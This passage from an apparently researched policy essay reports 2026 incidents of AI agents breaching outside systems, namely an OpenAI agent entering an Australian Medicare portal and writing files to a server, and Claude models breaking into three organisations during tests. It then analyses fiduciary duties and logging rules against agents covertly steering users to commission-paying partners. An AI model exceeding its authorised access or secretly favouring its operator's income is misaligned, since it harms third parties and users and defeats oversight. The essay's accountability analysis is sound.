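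The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks a thorough investigator would need, including the ability to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. An investigator looking for hidden commercial interests would also need contracts and payment records, which aren't on the list.

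### Medicare and the breaches at Anthropic

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending. The portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use, not patients' medical histories. The agent's operator noticed the breach before the government did. Government systems failed to detect it, and prime minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

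OpenAI found the breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing earlier agent activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it notified the government, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

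OpenAI's self-report was an email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Someone read it on 11 September, and on 15 September the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity. Services Australia didn't ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, 11 days after the email was read.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing earlier activity, so the evidence had presumably been in its records since June. The company looked only when a scandal over a different breach forced it to. Arthur Andersen's collapse had a similar effect on the auditors who took over its clients.

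The Australian Signals Directorate is now leading an outside investigation. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent also wrote files onto an internal server, and investigators are checking whether it reached three other systems. OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Both OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that it reached patients' data.

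Anthropic disclosed breaches by its own models on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that month, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that two Claude models and an internal one had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest tests took place in April, about three months or more before the disclosure. Jose and Thomas add that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

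Like ACFE's survey, this list of incidents leaves out whatever nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. It is also unclear how much the incidents reveal about commercial bias, which is slower and harder to notice. Hugging Face had a security team looking for intruders, but a traveller whose AI agent books an overpriced hotel gets a normal confirmation and room, and has no reason to investigate.

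### Should AI companies be fiduciaries?

In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief published by Stanford University in August, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that the law protect that traveller by making the developers and deployers of AI agents fiduciaries for their users. A deployer is the company that offers the agent to the public, and is usually also its operator. The duty would apply only when an agent acts on a user's behalf, and only to the task the user has delegated.

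The duty would fall on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose it without new legislation. In the traditional law of agency, the principal must be able to control the agent, and a user has little control over the company behind an AI agent. They want Congress to create the duty, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already owe similar duties.

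Under the proposal, a company would have to disclose any referral fee, revenue-sharing deal or other commercial relationship that could influence its agent. It also couldn't steer users towards its own products or its partners' in ways that materially harm the users' interests. It could use the data its agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. For certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions, the agent would need the user's approval first.

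Genasci Smith and colleagues give Amazon's shopping agent as one example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced a feature that buys products from other websites on a customer's behalf, and a year later it combined this with an assistant that draws on the customer's shopping history. Amazon earns money from its own sales and from advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs the company's products against alternatives, or whether its recommendations favour the company's profits or advertising partners. They don't show that the agent steers customers towards products that benefit Amazon, so the example is evidence of a conflict of interest rather than of disloyal conduct.

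They argue that disclosure alone can't solve this problem. It helps only if a user has the time and skill to judge what the company discloses, and can go elsewhere if she dislikes it. An AI agent makes this harder because the user may never see which options it rejected or how it chose. The agent may also accept a website's terms without showing them to her.

Suppose a booking agent displays the sentence "We may earn a commission from some partners". This is true, but a traveller who reads it doesn't know whether her hotel pays a commission, or whether a better one two streets away was £40 cheaper. To find out, she would have to repeat the search she wanted the agent to do for her.

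The research on American doctors supports part of this argument, because publishing drug companies' payments to them seems to have had little effect on what they prescribe. However, the flight-booking tests suggest that users who think to ask for a neutral comparison table can often protect themselves without any new legal duty.

### The conflict with shareholders

The best-known objection to proposals like this comes from Lina Khan and David Pozen's 2019 article *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, which responded to a plan to make social media companies fiduciaries for their users' data. Khan and Pozen pointed out that company directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a business that profits from advertising will often do better by acting against its users' interests. A law that also required loyalty to users would leave directors with a fundamental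 conflict.

Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and finance companies already manage such conflicts, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. They would also limit the duty to particular functions, as American pension law does. This answer is reasonable for a company that charges users for its agent, but less convincing for a free shopping agent funded by commissions, because a strict duty could eliminate most of that income. The proposal would not ban commissions, so a court would have to decide how much steering "materially" harms a user.

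The duty would also be hard to enforce. Suppose an agent books hotels for 100,000 travellers and steers each to a partner hotel that costs £15 more than an equally good rival. The travellers lose £1.5 million in total, but hardly any would sue over £15, even if they knew about it. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that users can't see such breaches and that individual losses would usually be small, so they want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

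If an agent deletes a user's emails by mistake, the incident might well be reported honestly, since the company has little reason to hide it. A company that deliberately steers travellers to its partners would have to report its own misconduct. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, it would have a reason to do so only if someone else was likely to find out, and the brief doesn't propose independent audits, which could create that risk.

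It also doesn't require companies to record the options their agents reject. To prove that an agent steered a traveller, a court would need to know which other hotels were available then and what they cost. By the time of a lawsuit, there may be no record of those prices. Trust law resolves doubts against a trustee who keeps poor accounts. If the same rule applied to AI companies, they would have a strong reason to keep records of the rejected offers.

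The operator that takes £2,000 per order from Firm X would plainly breach a duty to disclose commissions. But Genasci Smith and colleagues' proposal concerns consumers, so it would not cover a company that rents purchasing software. The company would have to rely on its contract with the operator or persuade a court to find a duty of loyalty.

### What the law requires companies to log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the systems are working. Providers and deployers must keep their logs for at least six months, and a regulator can ask the provider for access.

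These duties aren't yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that a law which took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Keeping logs for six months would have been long enough for OpenAI to find the Medicare breach, but it is short for a commercial conflict. The typical workplace fraud in ACFE's survey lasted a year. If a company discovered such a scheme only at the end, the operator might already have deleted the first half of the log.

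The bigger limitation is which systems the Act covers. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that it classes systems by their intended use, so it can miss an agent that favours products which earn its platform a commission. Software that orders machine parts or books hotels would not normally be high-risk. A high-risk system, such as one that assesses loan applications, has to log events in its operation, but Article 12 doesn't require a record of undisclosed payments from a lender to the operator.

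For most of the listed uses, the Act also has the provider check its own system against the rules before putting it on the market. An outside body must approve some regulated products, but it assesses whether they meet safety requirements and has no general duty to search for secret commissions.

The US Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law on AI agents. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the replacement as narrower, with most of its obligations limited to transparency. Such broad state laws typically apply when an AI system helps make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or insurance, so they too would not cover most purchases.

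Existing consumer law comes closer to covering undisclosed commissions. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and its endorsement guidelines require people to disclose connections that might affect how much weight a recommendation deserves. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should in theory apply to AI agents, but it is unclear whether the FTC will enforce them that way. The 2024 AI cases they cite involved companies that exaggerated what their products could do.

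The guidelines require disclosure but not a log or an audit. If the FTC investigated an operator, however, it could demand transcripts, contracts and payment records, including the records of Firm X's commissions. As with a court's roaming inquiry into a trustee's affairs, someone would first have to be suspicious enough to start the investigation.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft as of August 2026, would have providers of AI agents register with the FTC, which would keep a list of those that met basic privacy and security standards. The bill would also prohibit agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. That wording could cover an agent that earns its provider a hidden commission, even if the agent's answer is accurate.

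The draft would also have a federal agency develop ways to verify which company is behind an AI agent and what its user has authorised. An agent often logs in with its user's credentials, so a bank or shop can't tell them apart. A verified identity would make it easier to trace an unauthorised purchase to the right operator, but it wouldn't reveal that the seller was paying that operator. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the draft doesn't yet require registered companies to adopt the new standard.

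Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and produced ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, including auditability. The principles are guidance, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty. A company could also make its agents' actions fully auditable while keeping its commission agreements in a separate file.

Open Payments publicly records what drug companies pay doctors. Neither the EU's logging duty nor the American rules and proposals described here would create a similar public record of what suppliers pay the operators of AI agents.
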